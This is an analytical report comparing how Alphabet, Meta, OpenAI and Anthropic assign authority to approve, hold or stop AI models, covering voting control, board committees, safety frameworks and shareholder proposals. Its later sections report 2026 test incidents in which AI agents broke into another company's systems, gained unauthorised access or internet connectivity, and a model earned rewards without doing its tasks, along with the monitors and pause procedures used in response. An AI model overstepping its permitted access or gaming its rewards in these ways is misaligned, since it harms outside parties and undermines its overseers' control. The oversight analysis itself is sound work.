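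No comparable internal messages have featured in the known disputes at Google DeepMind. Its failed bid for independence and the argument over the Pentagon contract became public through interviews, unnamed sources and an open letter. Lawsuits could make internal records public. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* reports that Google, OpenAI and the companion company Character.AI face consumer safety and wrongful death suits over their chatbots. A plaintiff suing over Gemini could ask for the minutes of the Launch Review forum, which might reveal more about who can refuse a release than all four versions of Google's framework.

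Companies can often keep such documents out of court by settling. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to resolve claims by 47 states and several other jurisdictions, a week after one of the trials began in California. New Mexico did not join, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. If Torrez had settled before January, the public might never have seen the messages about parental controls.

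This AI decision was easier to trace because the developer was part of a larger company. Torrez was already suing over Facebook and Instagram when Meta put AI companions on its platforms, so he could extend that lawsuit to cover them. A parent company with billions of users attracts lawsuits that a small AI developer might avoid. Those lawsuits are much less likely to expose a dispute about training or internal use, because a model that never leaves the company may not injure anyone who could sue.

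## Boards and controlling shareholders at Alphabet and Meta

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, where he is chief executive and chairman. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together control 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, but they no longer run it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has almost no votes. The directors of either company can dismiss its chief executive, but neither company lists approving an AI model among the duties of its board or committees. The directors' power over a release is therefore mostly indirect, and at Meta they would have to use it against Zuckerberg, who can replace them.

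### How a minority of the shares outvotes the majority

Both companies have issued shares with different numbers of votes. Most figures below come from the documents each company sent shareholders before its 2026 annual meeting: Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The Class C count comes from Alphabet's quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026). The last row is calculated from the share counts.

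| April 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares, one vote each | 5,824 million | 2,196 million |
| Class B shares, ten votes each | 836 million | 342 million |
| Class C shares, no vote | 5,456 million | None |
| Total votes | 14,181 million | 5,620 million |
| Controlling holders' votes | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | Zuckerberg 60.8% |
| Their part of all shares | About 6.2% | About 13.5% |

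Zuckerberg controls 3,419 million of Meta's 5,620 million votes, or 60.8%, but holds only 342.5 million of its 2,538 million shares. His 341.8 million Class B shares carry 3,418 million votes, and he controls another 0.6 million votes through Class A shares.

In a company with only these two classes, the holder of the ten-vote shares needs slightly more than one share in eleven, or 9.1% of the total, to outvote everyone else. At exactly one in eleven, the ten votes from that share would tie with the ten votes from the other shares. Zuckerberg could therefore sell nearly a third of his stock and keep his majority, assuming the shares he sold became one-vote Class A shares.

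At Alphabet, Page has 389.1 million Class B shares and Brin has 358.9 million, which together carry 7.48 billion votes. They need an even smaller stake than Zuckerberg does to keep control, because almost half of Alphabet's shares are Class C, which have no vote. Alphabet's ownership table leaves out Class C, so the founders may own more than 6.2% of the company. Alphabet also pays its employees in Class C shares. In June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million of them for the employee plan, which will reduce the founders' stake over time without reducing their votes.

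Neither of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed about replacing a director, the holders of the other 47.3% of the votes would decide. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority by himself, so he can replace a director without anyone's agreement.

Meta has also arranged for control to change slowly if Mark Zuckerberg loses his voting majority. All its directors now stand for election every year. If the Class B shares carried less than half of the votes, the board would automatically divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and shareholders would normally need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

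### Dismissing a chief executive and approving a model

Suppose a safety reviewer believes a model is too dangerous to launch, and her written objection somehow reaches an independent director, one with no management job or other disqualifying tie to the company.

At Meta, the director could take it to Robert Kimmitt, the Lead Independent Director, who can call a special board meeting. Eleven of the twelve directors elected in May 2026 are independent. They could tell Zuckerberg to hold the model and dismiss him as chief executive if he refused, because Meta states that its executive officers serve at the board's discretion. Zuckerberg could then use his votes to replace the directors at the next annual meeting, or sooner if Meta's rules allow it. The directors know this, so they would probably confront him only over something very serious. Still, they could keep the model on hold until he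 replaced them, and a few months might be enough to fix its safeguards.

Alphabet's board could act on the same objection more easily. Seven of its ten directors are independent, including the chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. Pichai owns 227,560 voting shares, which carry less than 0.002% of the votes. He could not retaliate against the directors unless Page and Brin both took his side, so he would have good reason to do what the board asked.

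Dismissing a chief executive is still a poor way to stop a model, because it is slow and public, and the model goes ahead unless the successor orders a hold. A routine approval power would apply to every model, including the ones nobody had complained about. To use it well, directors would need the test results before each launch, enough technical help to understand them, and time to meet. Meta's board met eight times in 2025. Between April and October 2026 the company released at least four versions of its Muse models, so approving each one would have taken up a good part of the board's year.

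One reason to keep directors out of routine approvals is that most have other jobs. Another is that a board approving every model might soon be signing whatever management proposed. A more practical arrangement would require the company to tell a committee whenever an executive overruled a safety objection. The committee would then see only the contested cases, where an independent opinion matters most.

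The boards also have weak formal ties to the people who run the labs. Meta's list of executive officers in April 2026 did not include Alexandr Wang, although he approves its frontier models, so the committee that evaluates executive officers and sets their pay has no stated duty to evaluate him. Demis Hassabis, who still ran Google DeepMind at the time, was also not on Alphabet's list of directors and executive officers. But Alphabet's compensation committee reviews the performance of "senior management", which could include the head of the lab.

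### Which committees oversee AI

Both companies reorganised their board committees in 2025. The duties below are the ones they list in their proxy statements.

| Committee | Duties closest to AI | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Risk and Compliance | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks | One, after its creation in October |
| Alphabet, Audit | Financial risks; reliability and capacity of infrastructure | Thirteen |
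| Alphabet, Executive | Certain high-level business and strategic matters | None |
| Meta, Audit & Privacy | Product compliance, including generative AI | Five, after its creation in June |
| Meta, Risk & Strategy | Strategy for technology and product development | Two, after its creation in June |

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee seems the best place to take a safety dispute. It can request information from management, recommend the appointment of risk executives, and investigate any matter with full access to the company's records and employees. To find out who approved Gemini 4 Argon, its members could presumably demand the minutes of the Launch Review forum. In control-structure terms, the committee can get excellent feedback but has no control action of its own over a model. To halt one, it would have to persuade Pichai or the full board to give the order.

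The committee may add less scrutiny than its creation suggests, because its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee. Separate committees give each subject its own agenda, but the same people have to find time for both.

Alphabet's Executive Committee consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, so it would seem the obvious place for the founders to settle a major question about AI with the chief executive. It didn't meet in 2025, so if Brin influenced decisions about Gemini that year, he did so as a member of the full board or informally. Directors also sit on the AGI Futures Council, but Google describes it as making recommendations, so it too has no stated power over releases.

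The duties of Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee explicitly include generative AI as part of product compliance. This fits Meta's framework, which gives the board general oversight of compliance. The committee could reasonably ask whether Wang followed the framework, for example by checking that someone had validated a model's safeguards before he approved it. It is less clear whether the committee could fault his judgement if he had followed every step.

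The Risk & Strategy Committee might be able to do that, since it advises the board on how to balance growth against risk. But its listed duties are mostly about strategy and new opportunities, and it can only recommend. Kimmitt wrote to shareholders that the board had overseen the development of frontier models in 2025, along with hiring and infrastructure. The directors had also seen the Muse agent months before its launch. Meta's directors therefore learn about AI products early and could object even without a formal vote.

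### What shareholders asked for

Alphabet's shareholders voted on several AI proposals at the 5 June 2026 meeting. Proposal 12, from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors, was the most relevant to who can halt an AI model. The investors wanted the Audit Committee's charter to include formal oversight of how the company develops and deploys AI, including risks to human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025, after including them since 2020.

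The board recommended a vote against the proposal. It said that assigning AI to one committee was unnecessary because all the directors already discuss it regularly. It added that the Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI-related risks "as needed" and that broad charters let committees respond to new problems. Flexibility is a sensible aim, but under this arrangement someone must decide that AI needs the committee's attention. The managers who supply most of the committee's information could be slow to raise a problem they caused.

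Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) gives the vote totals but does not break them down by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data vendor, estimates outside support by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board and removing those votes. This also removes the votes of Class B holders other than the founders. The middle column below applies this assumption only to Page and Brin.

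| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Support as counted | Without Page and Brin | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Commission an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Report on the risks of misusing data for AI | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 78.7% | 95.9% |

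The estimates are upper limits. If some of the removed shares didn't vote, or voted for a proposal, true outside support was lower.

The founders' votes decided the proposal on equal voting, but probably none of the three on AI. Even without Class B votes, fewer than one vote in eight would have supported formal AI oversight by the Audit Committee. Some investors may have accepted the board's argument, and others may have wanted oversight but preferred a different committee. On this evidence, outside shareholders would not have demanded that directors supervise AI more closely if they had controlled Alphabet. Support for the data proposal hardly changed from the year before, when it received 12.3%.

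Passing the AI proposals would not have given directors a veto either. Proposal 12 asked the Audit Committee to review AI policies and discuss significant matters with the full board, and the other two asked for reports. The misinformation proposal does include an example of a halt after launch. Its sponsor, Vancity Investment Management, wrote that Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a tool for developers, in October 2025 after a US senator alleged that the model had invented serious criminal accusations about her. Vancity gave the month and an apparent reason but did not identify who made the decision. The removal affected only one way of using the model, because people can also download Gemma's weights and run it themselves.

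*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that Proposal 12 prompted Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee before the vote. That seems unlikely, because the printed proposal contains criticism of the changes Alphabet made that same month, so it came too late to be the cause. Pressure from earlier critics may have contributed.

The sponsors also cited a recent settlement of a derivative lawsuit (a case shareholders bring on a company's behalf, usually against its directors) as an example of how weak AI governance can become expensive. They did not identify an AI failure behind the lawsuit or a reform that would affect a model's release, so their statement is poor evidence that the settlement changed who can stop Gemini. A settlement could still matter indirectly if it improved how legal and compliance warnings reached the board.

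On 27 May 2026, Meta shareholders voted on two AI proposals, one for a report on the risks of using data improperly in AI and the other for a data protection assessment of Meta's chatbots. The board responded to both by describing its existing privacy programme and the Audit & Privacy Committee's oversight. Shareholders rejected both, along with the other outside proposals, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026).

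The proposals could not pass once Zuckerberg opposed them. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the votes took part in the meeting, and his shares made up about 66% of the votes present. A proposal he voted against could therefore receive at most about 34%, even if every other shareholder supported it. At Alphabet, the equivalent limit for a proposal that both founders opposed was just under 40%.

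Another proposal asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class from 2027. Frerichs (2026), the treasurer of Illinois, urged other shareholders to support it. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were sufficient. The breakdown would have shown directors how many outside investors wanted closer supervision of AI, without changing the outcome of any vote. That number is hard to see when one person casts most of the votes.

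### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Google and Meta signed the voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, which covers board committees and outside auditors. Each company already has committees that it could present as meeting the part on board committees. The accord's effect on halt authority depends on what those committees may do after bad news. A committee would gain such authority if a high-risk model could not be released without its approval, but would remain an adviser if it only received a quarterly summary.

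An outside auditor could be more useful for reconstructing decisions. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audits both companies' accounts, but a financial audit does not establish whether a model was safe to release or who objected. An AI auditor with access to launch records could check whether the right person had approved each model, whether any safety reviewer had objected, and what happened next. The auditor would have to publish at least its conclusions for this to help anyone outside the company.

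Meta already has a similar arrangement for privacy. Under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission, an independent assessor reviews the company's privacy practices every two years. The Audit & Privacy Committee oversees the choice of assessor and reads the assessments, and its members must meet special independence requirements. Management can't drop the arrangement on its own, because the order is binding. A company could copy the rest of the structure for AI fairly easily, but a voluntary accord would not be binding in the same way.

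### Founders who run the company and founders who don't

Page was Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president from October 2015 to December 2019. So for much of the time that DeepMind was negotiating for independence, the people with voting control of Alphabet also ran it, much as Zuckerberg runs Meta now. When they stepped down, they kept their votes but handed daily decisions to a chief executive who could be fired.

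This makes the fifth question, who can overrule the people who approve a model, harder to answer at Alphabet. At Meta, the line of authority runs from Wang to Zuckerberg and more or less ends there. The board has legal authority over Zuckerberg, but he controls the election of its members. At Alphabet, the line runs from Koray Kavukcuoglu to Pichai, then to a mostly independent board, and finally to two founders who have to agree. Alphabet therefore has more people who might stop a dangerous launch or overrule a hold. The voting percentages are stated, but it is an inference that any of these people could use their votes to settle a dispute about a particular model, since neither company describes such a case.

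Alphabet's board defends the share structure as protection against short-term pressure, which has some relevance to safety. When Alphabet's shares fell during the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a chief executive without patient controlling shareholders might have launched a bad model for fear of a shareholder revolt. Zuckerberg could likewise delay Muse for months without worrying about his job. However, the structure also protects a founder who ignores a warning and launches anyway, so it makes the outcome depend more on the founder's judgement without making caution more likely.

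Outsiders at least know who makes that judgement at Meta. Page has no management role at Alphabet, but Brin works with its AI researchers. Brin also sits on the board and holds a quarter of the votes, so Kavukcuoglu might find a request from him hard to refuse.

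## The same questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising business above them, so if a parent company makes halt authority harder to trace, theirs should be easier to trace than Google DeepMind's or Meta's. OpenAI's is easier to trace in its written rules, which identify who advises, who decides and who can reverse the decision. Anthropic involves more people in its biggest decisions but leaves itself more freedom about what to do. However, when both companies stopped parts of their training in 2026, neither said who had given the order.

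### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, "High" or "Critical". If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or adding safeguards.

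The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. The board ranks above Leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different one.

Suppose the safety reviewer from the earlier examples works at OpenAI and thinks a model's safeguards are too weak. Her objection could reach the advisory group through the safeguards report, and the group could recommend a hold, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, could launch the model anyway. OpenAI is unusually explicit that leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement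 among them. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The group is therefore an adviser, much like Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, and it depends in the same way on the person it advises. But OpenAI's framework makes this clear without readers having to compare two passages. The group also has some power at the start of the process, since it approves the descriptions of what could go wrong and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model.

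OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. If Altman released a model against the group's advice, there should be a written recommendation against the release, and a fair number of people could find out about it. Meta's framework does not require anyone to put an objection in writing.

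The rules clearly give the board the power to reverse Altman's decisions, but it is much less certain that the board could use that power in practice. Altman left the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, which makes the committee more independent of him. But in November 2023 the board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Although that dispute was not about halting a particular model, and most of the directors have changed since, it suggests that overruling him could have serious consequences for the board.

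The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI therefore also has a kind of parent, but one that has no products to launch. The post, dated 18 November, describes the committee's role more loosely than the framework does. It says decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, whereas in the framework the group reviews every covered deployment.

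### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI's strictest rule requires it to "halt further development" of models at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, Google removed its sentence about a hold, and in 2026, Meta replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations".

The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for its unreleased model Astra. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and concluded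 that the safeguards were good enough for a release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI arguably never had to obey the order to halt. The order applies from when a model reaches the threshold until the company specifies adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced both in the same post. For the 25 days before that, Astra was only possibly Critical. The framework does require extra safeguards while OpenAI develops a model it expects to reach the threshold, and a partial pause fits that requirement reasonably well. A stricter reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all development on 7 August because it could not rule out the Critical rating.

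Google's framework has a similar weakness, because whoever judges when there is enough evidence also decides when the rule starts to apply. At OpenAI the advisory group makes that judgement, so an outsider at least knows which body to ask.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI seems to have reached that level sooner than it had planned.

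The framework implies that Altman or his designee approved Astra's release, but *Path to Astra* describes the decision only as something "we believe". Alexandr Wang's approval of Muse Spark at Meta is also an inference.

### Who can stop a training run at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from 18 August 2026, gives the most specific answer to the fourth question from any of the four companies. Automated monitors watch training runs and tests in which a capable model can use tools, as well as all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is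 a false alarm.

These teams don't need to convince an executive that something is wrong. If they are still unsure after half an hour, they should stop the run, and a disagreement between the safety and research teams presumably counts as being unsure. This protects against cases where a team sees the danger but the company takes too long to decide.

Still, the two periods add up to an hour, long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal. By November OpenAI had also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the November post. The Control Room works through the shared systems that run the models, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch. It makes the last step much faster, but people still have to decide to give the order.

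OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from the research environment to OpenAI employees, and another before it goes to the public. For internal use, Google requires approval only when it considers the use high-risk.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so whoever sets the computing budget has some influence over how often anyone learns of a reason to stop.

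### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) publicly lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which started in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced a roadmap of safety goals and public Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models.

The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to delay dangerous development. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The company already had this power, and the new version does not assign it to anybody.

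The policy is more specific about large advances in capability. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts four "veto points", held by the CSO (probably the chief science officer), the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust, a small body of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, to eventually elect a majority of the board.

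The board and the Trust matter most when Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because of marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what competitors have already released. Both must then approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This check is sensible because an executive with a product to launch will be tempted to argue that rivals have already done the same, and the check means persuading people who gain nothing from the launch.

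Google and OpenAI accept versions of the same argument. Google may conclude that a release adds little risk, and its unnamed governance function gives the approval. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must publicly admit doing so and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, but the framework does not require the board's agreement.

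Version 3.2 gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In control-structure terms, the Trust now gets better feedback, some of which management does not control, but it has no new power over the models themselves.

thezvi doubts that any of this binds the company. Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, he argues, so an outsider has to trust that it will do what it thinks is right. The same is true of the other three frameworks. But the objection is more serious for Anthropic, since its policy relies so heavily on judgement and had just dropped a promise that some people had relied on.

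Anthropic has at least reported its own breaches. In October 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some others had skipped basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. These failures were small, and Anthropic judged that they had posed little risk. Few companies publish such a list, and doing so makes Anthropic's other statements about its compliance a little more credible. Employees can also report suspected breaches, and since early 2026 they have been able to ask informally about possible violations.

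The outline of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a review process that precedes a model's internal deployment. Anthropic therefore treats internal use as a separate decision, as OpenAI does.

### Counting the answers

The table below compares how fully the four developers answer the six questions in their documents and their executives' public statements. A full answer identifies a role or a body, and for the last question it would also need a date and a reason. "Partly" means the company describes the power without saying who holds it, or its answer covers only some cases.

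| Question | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Partly: its staff, with outside testers | Director of Alignment and Risk, with the Chief AI Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Partly: the company's Risk Reports, with outside reviewers |
| Who approves release? | Launch Review forum | Chief AI Officer | Chief executive or designee | CSO and chief executive; board and Trust for some decisions |
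| Who can hold a release? | No answer | Chief AI Officer | Chief executive or designee; the board | The same four |
| Who can stop training or internal use? | Partly: an unnamed function, for some internal use | No answer | Safety, security and research teams, after an alert | Partly: board and Trust, for some decisions |
| Who can overrule them? | No answer | No answer | The board | Partly: board and Trust, for some decisions |
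| Is there a dated record? | Partly: Argon | Partly: the Muse agent | Partly: the 2026 pauses | Partly: the 2026 pauses |
| Full answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | At least 2 |

Anthropic's total is a minimum because it is based on the company's summaries of each version and on what GovAI and thezvi wrote about version 3.0. The full text of version 3.3 may contain more answers. The approvals probably still apply, since Anthropic's summaries of the three later versions do not mention any change to them.

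OpenAI does best by a clear margin and Google does worst. The order of Anthropic and Meta is uncertain, since Anthropic may well have three or more full answers. A full answer also covers only formal authority. OpenAI gets credit for its board's power to overrule Altman, even though the events of 2023 make that power look doubtful, and for naming a decision-maker, even though he can pass the job to anyone he likes.

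Only the row on who can overrule the approver divides the companies neatly by ownership. OpenAI answers that question and Anthropic partly answers it, but Google and Meta do not.

### The test incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to use their authority to halt a model in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In September, an OpenAI model still in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

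| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic's model at the UK institute | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | From April | Not given in Anthropic's account | 20 September |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 30 July | The institute, 4 August | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| Delay before disclosure | Three days | Three to four months for the earliest | Unknown | Five days at most |
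| What the company halted | Some use of models in research; reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run | Outside cyber tests and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk reinforcement learning | The same pauses | Training and testing of its most capable models |
| For how long | Two weeks for most of the training; until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks, with some work still paused on 31 August | The same pauses | 11 days |
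| Who was named as deciding | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody named in the reports |
| Outside report | METR's, published in August | METR's, planned on 31 August | The institute's own | None found |

The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from press coverage, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's incidents went back to April. Press Trust of India described OpenAI's disclosure of the September incident, and IT之家 reported how long the subsequent pause lasted. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

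The long delay at Anthropic is less damning than it looks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic investigated because of OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the company had probably not known about the incidents for most of that time. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards, and it admits that its security work had missed, above all, tests run by outside companies. Nobody could have used halt authority in April, however clearly a policy had assigned it, because the warning reached no one.

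The victim went public before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI handled the September incident much better. It noticed the problem itself, stopped the training, and disclosed what had happened within days. Better monitoring may explain the improvement, but one incident is little evidence.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped development altogether. Each company paused only the kinds of work it judged risky enough. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. Anthropic halted its tests of unreleased models at outside partners but kept selling its released models.

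### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI's executives explained the August pause in public. Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, told reporters that the training runs had to meet the new requirements, and that the time this took was "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke at a press briefing about how urgent the work was. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes both but does not report that either gave the order to pause.

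Glaese's description suggests there may not have been a single order for each piece of work. OpenAI set a security standard and examined each workload to see whether it could resume. In such a system, the person who certifies that a run meets the standard has the power to keep it on hold, and an executive in a hurry would pressure that person. OpenAI has published much of the standard but has not said who certifies the runs.

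Anthropic's account also uses "we" for almost every decision. The exception is in early April, when its security team "proactively directed a company-wide effort" to strengthen the company's defences. This took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Someone senior must have agreed to this, but it is still evidence that the security team had considerable authority in practice, while security teams at many companies can only advise.

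The same post describes two earlier interruptions to training. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. These environments are the simulated tasks that a model practises on, and Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of them. It put the faulty ones back only after fixing them.

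These are dated records of a company interrupting training for reasons related to safety, whereas the best-documented safety holds at Google and Meta, on Argon and the Muse agent, both concern a release. But a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act. It disclosed both interruptions only on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful before the incidents.

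Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. These reviewers already had the power to remove an environment and the information to justify it, so a clearer line of authority would not have helped much.

OpenAI has also held back a release. In its November post, it gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Again, the company gives the reason but doesn't say who made the decision.

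The outside reviews may not fill this gap. METR's review of the July incident examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. That is valuable for preventing another attack, but it would not normally establish which executive learned of the attack first or who wanted to resume training sooner. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that Anthropic had started testing again while its own METR review was still only planned, so the company made that decision without waiting for the findings.

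Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would be in a better position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who attends the right meetings could see whether anybody objected to resuming a training run and what happened to the objection. The public would benefit only if the evaluator could also publish those findings.

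On this evidence, Meta does better than both standalone developers in one respect. Mark Zuckerberg said, though only after a successful launch, that he had personally held Muse back. No executive at OpenAI or Anthropic is on record claiming personal responsibility for a 2026 pause.

### How much of the difference comes from ownership

Having a parent company plausibly makes the fifth question harder to answer. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally approves releases, so the next step up is the board, and one sentence in the framework is enough to describe it. The head of a lab inside a larger company reports to someone with a much bigger business to run. To answer the question fully, Google would have to state whether Sundar Pichai can overrule the Launch Review forum, and Meta would have to state whether Zuckerberg can overrule Wang. Either statement would make the parent's chief executive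 answerable for every contested model, so the company's lawyers might well prefer to leave it out.

Ownership can't explain the rest of the table. Meta names the officer who approves its models, so Google's vagueness is at least partly a choice in how it wrote its framework. Anthropic has no parent company, yet it describes its general power to pause without saying who would use it.

With only four companies in the comparison, one more sentence of disclosure can change the result. If Google listed the forum's members and explained where appeals go, it could gain two or three full answers and match or overtake Meta. OpenAI alone accounts for most of the gap between the standalone developers and the embedded ones.

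The standalone developers have also had more practice. Both published their first frameworks in 2023, whereas Google published its first in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. They may also have more to gain from publishing their rules. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. A detailed safety policy can help a young company attract researchers and customers, whom Google has plenty of other ways to attract. If so, embedded labs would be harder to trace because of what they compete on, rather than because a parent has added layers to the chain.

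The incidents are hard to compare with what happened at Google and Meta. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which announced the attack, so OpenAI had to explain itself in detail. Nobody outside Meta could force it to explain the Muse delay. Companies disclose more about their response when an incident is more serious and public, whoever owns them. Separating this effect from the effect of ownership would require comparing how the embedded labs handled test incidents of similar severity.

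Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of an open letter on slowing frontier development, which Amodei and Pachocki had signed and both companies had endorsed. If so, the pauses are weaker evidence that the companies' own control chains work, since executives who had just signed such a letter could hardly have continued development unchanged.

The law should matter less, because California's rules apply to all four companies. Google does not appear to have answered them with a separate document, as OpenAI (2026) did in May. Anthropic may soon also face the disclosure rules for listed companies, which would require it to tell investors more about its board and largest shareholders, as Alphabet and Meta already do. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of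 a Financial Times report, describes the company as preparing to list its shares and as having activated part of its safety policy. The summary is too indirect to count the activation as another use of halt authority.

Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also develop models inside larger companies, and their frameworks would allow a better test. The test is mainly whether they state who can overrule an approver, since Meta has already shown that a lab inside a larger company can name one. If all three leave that out, the pattern in the fifth row of the table would be hard to attribute to chance. If even one states it clearly, that would suggest Google and Meta could too.
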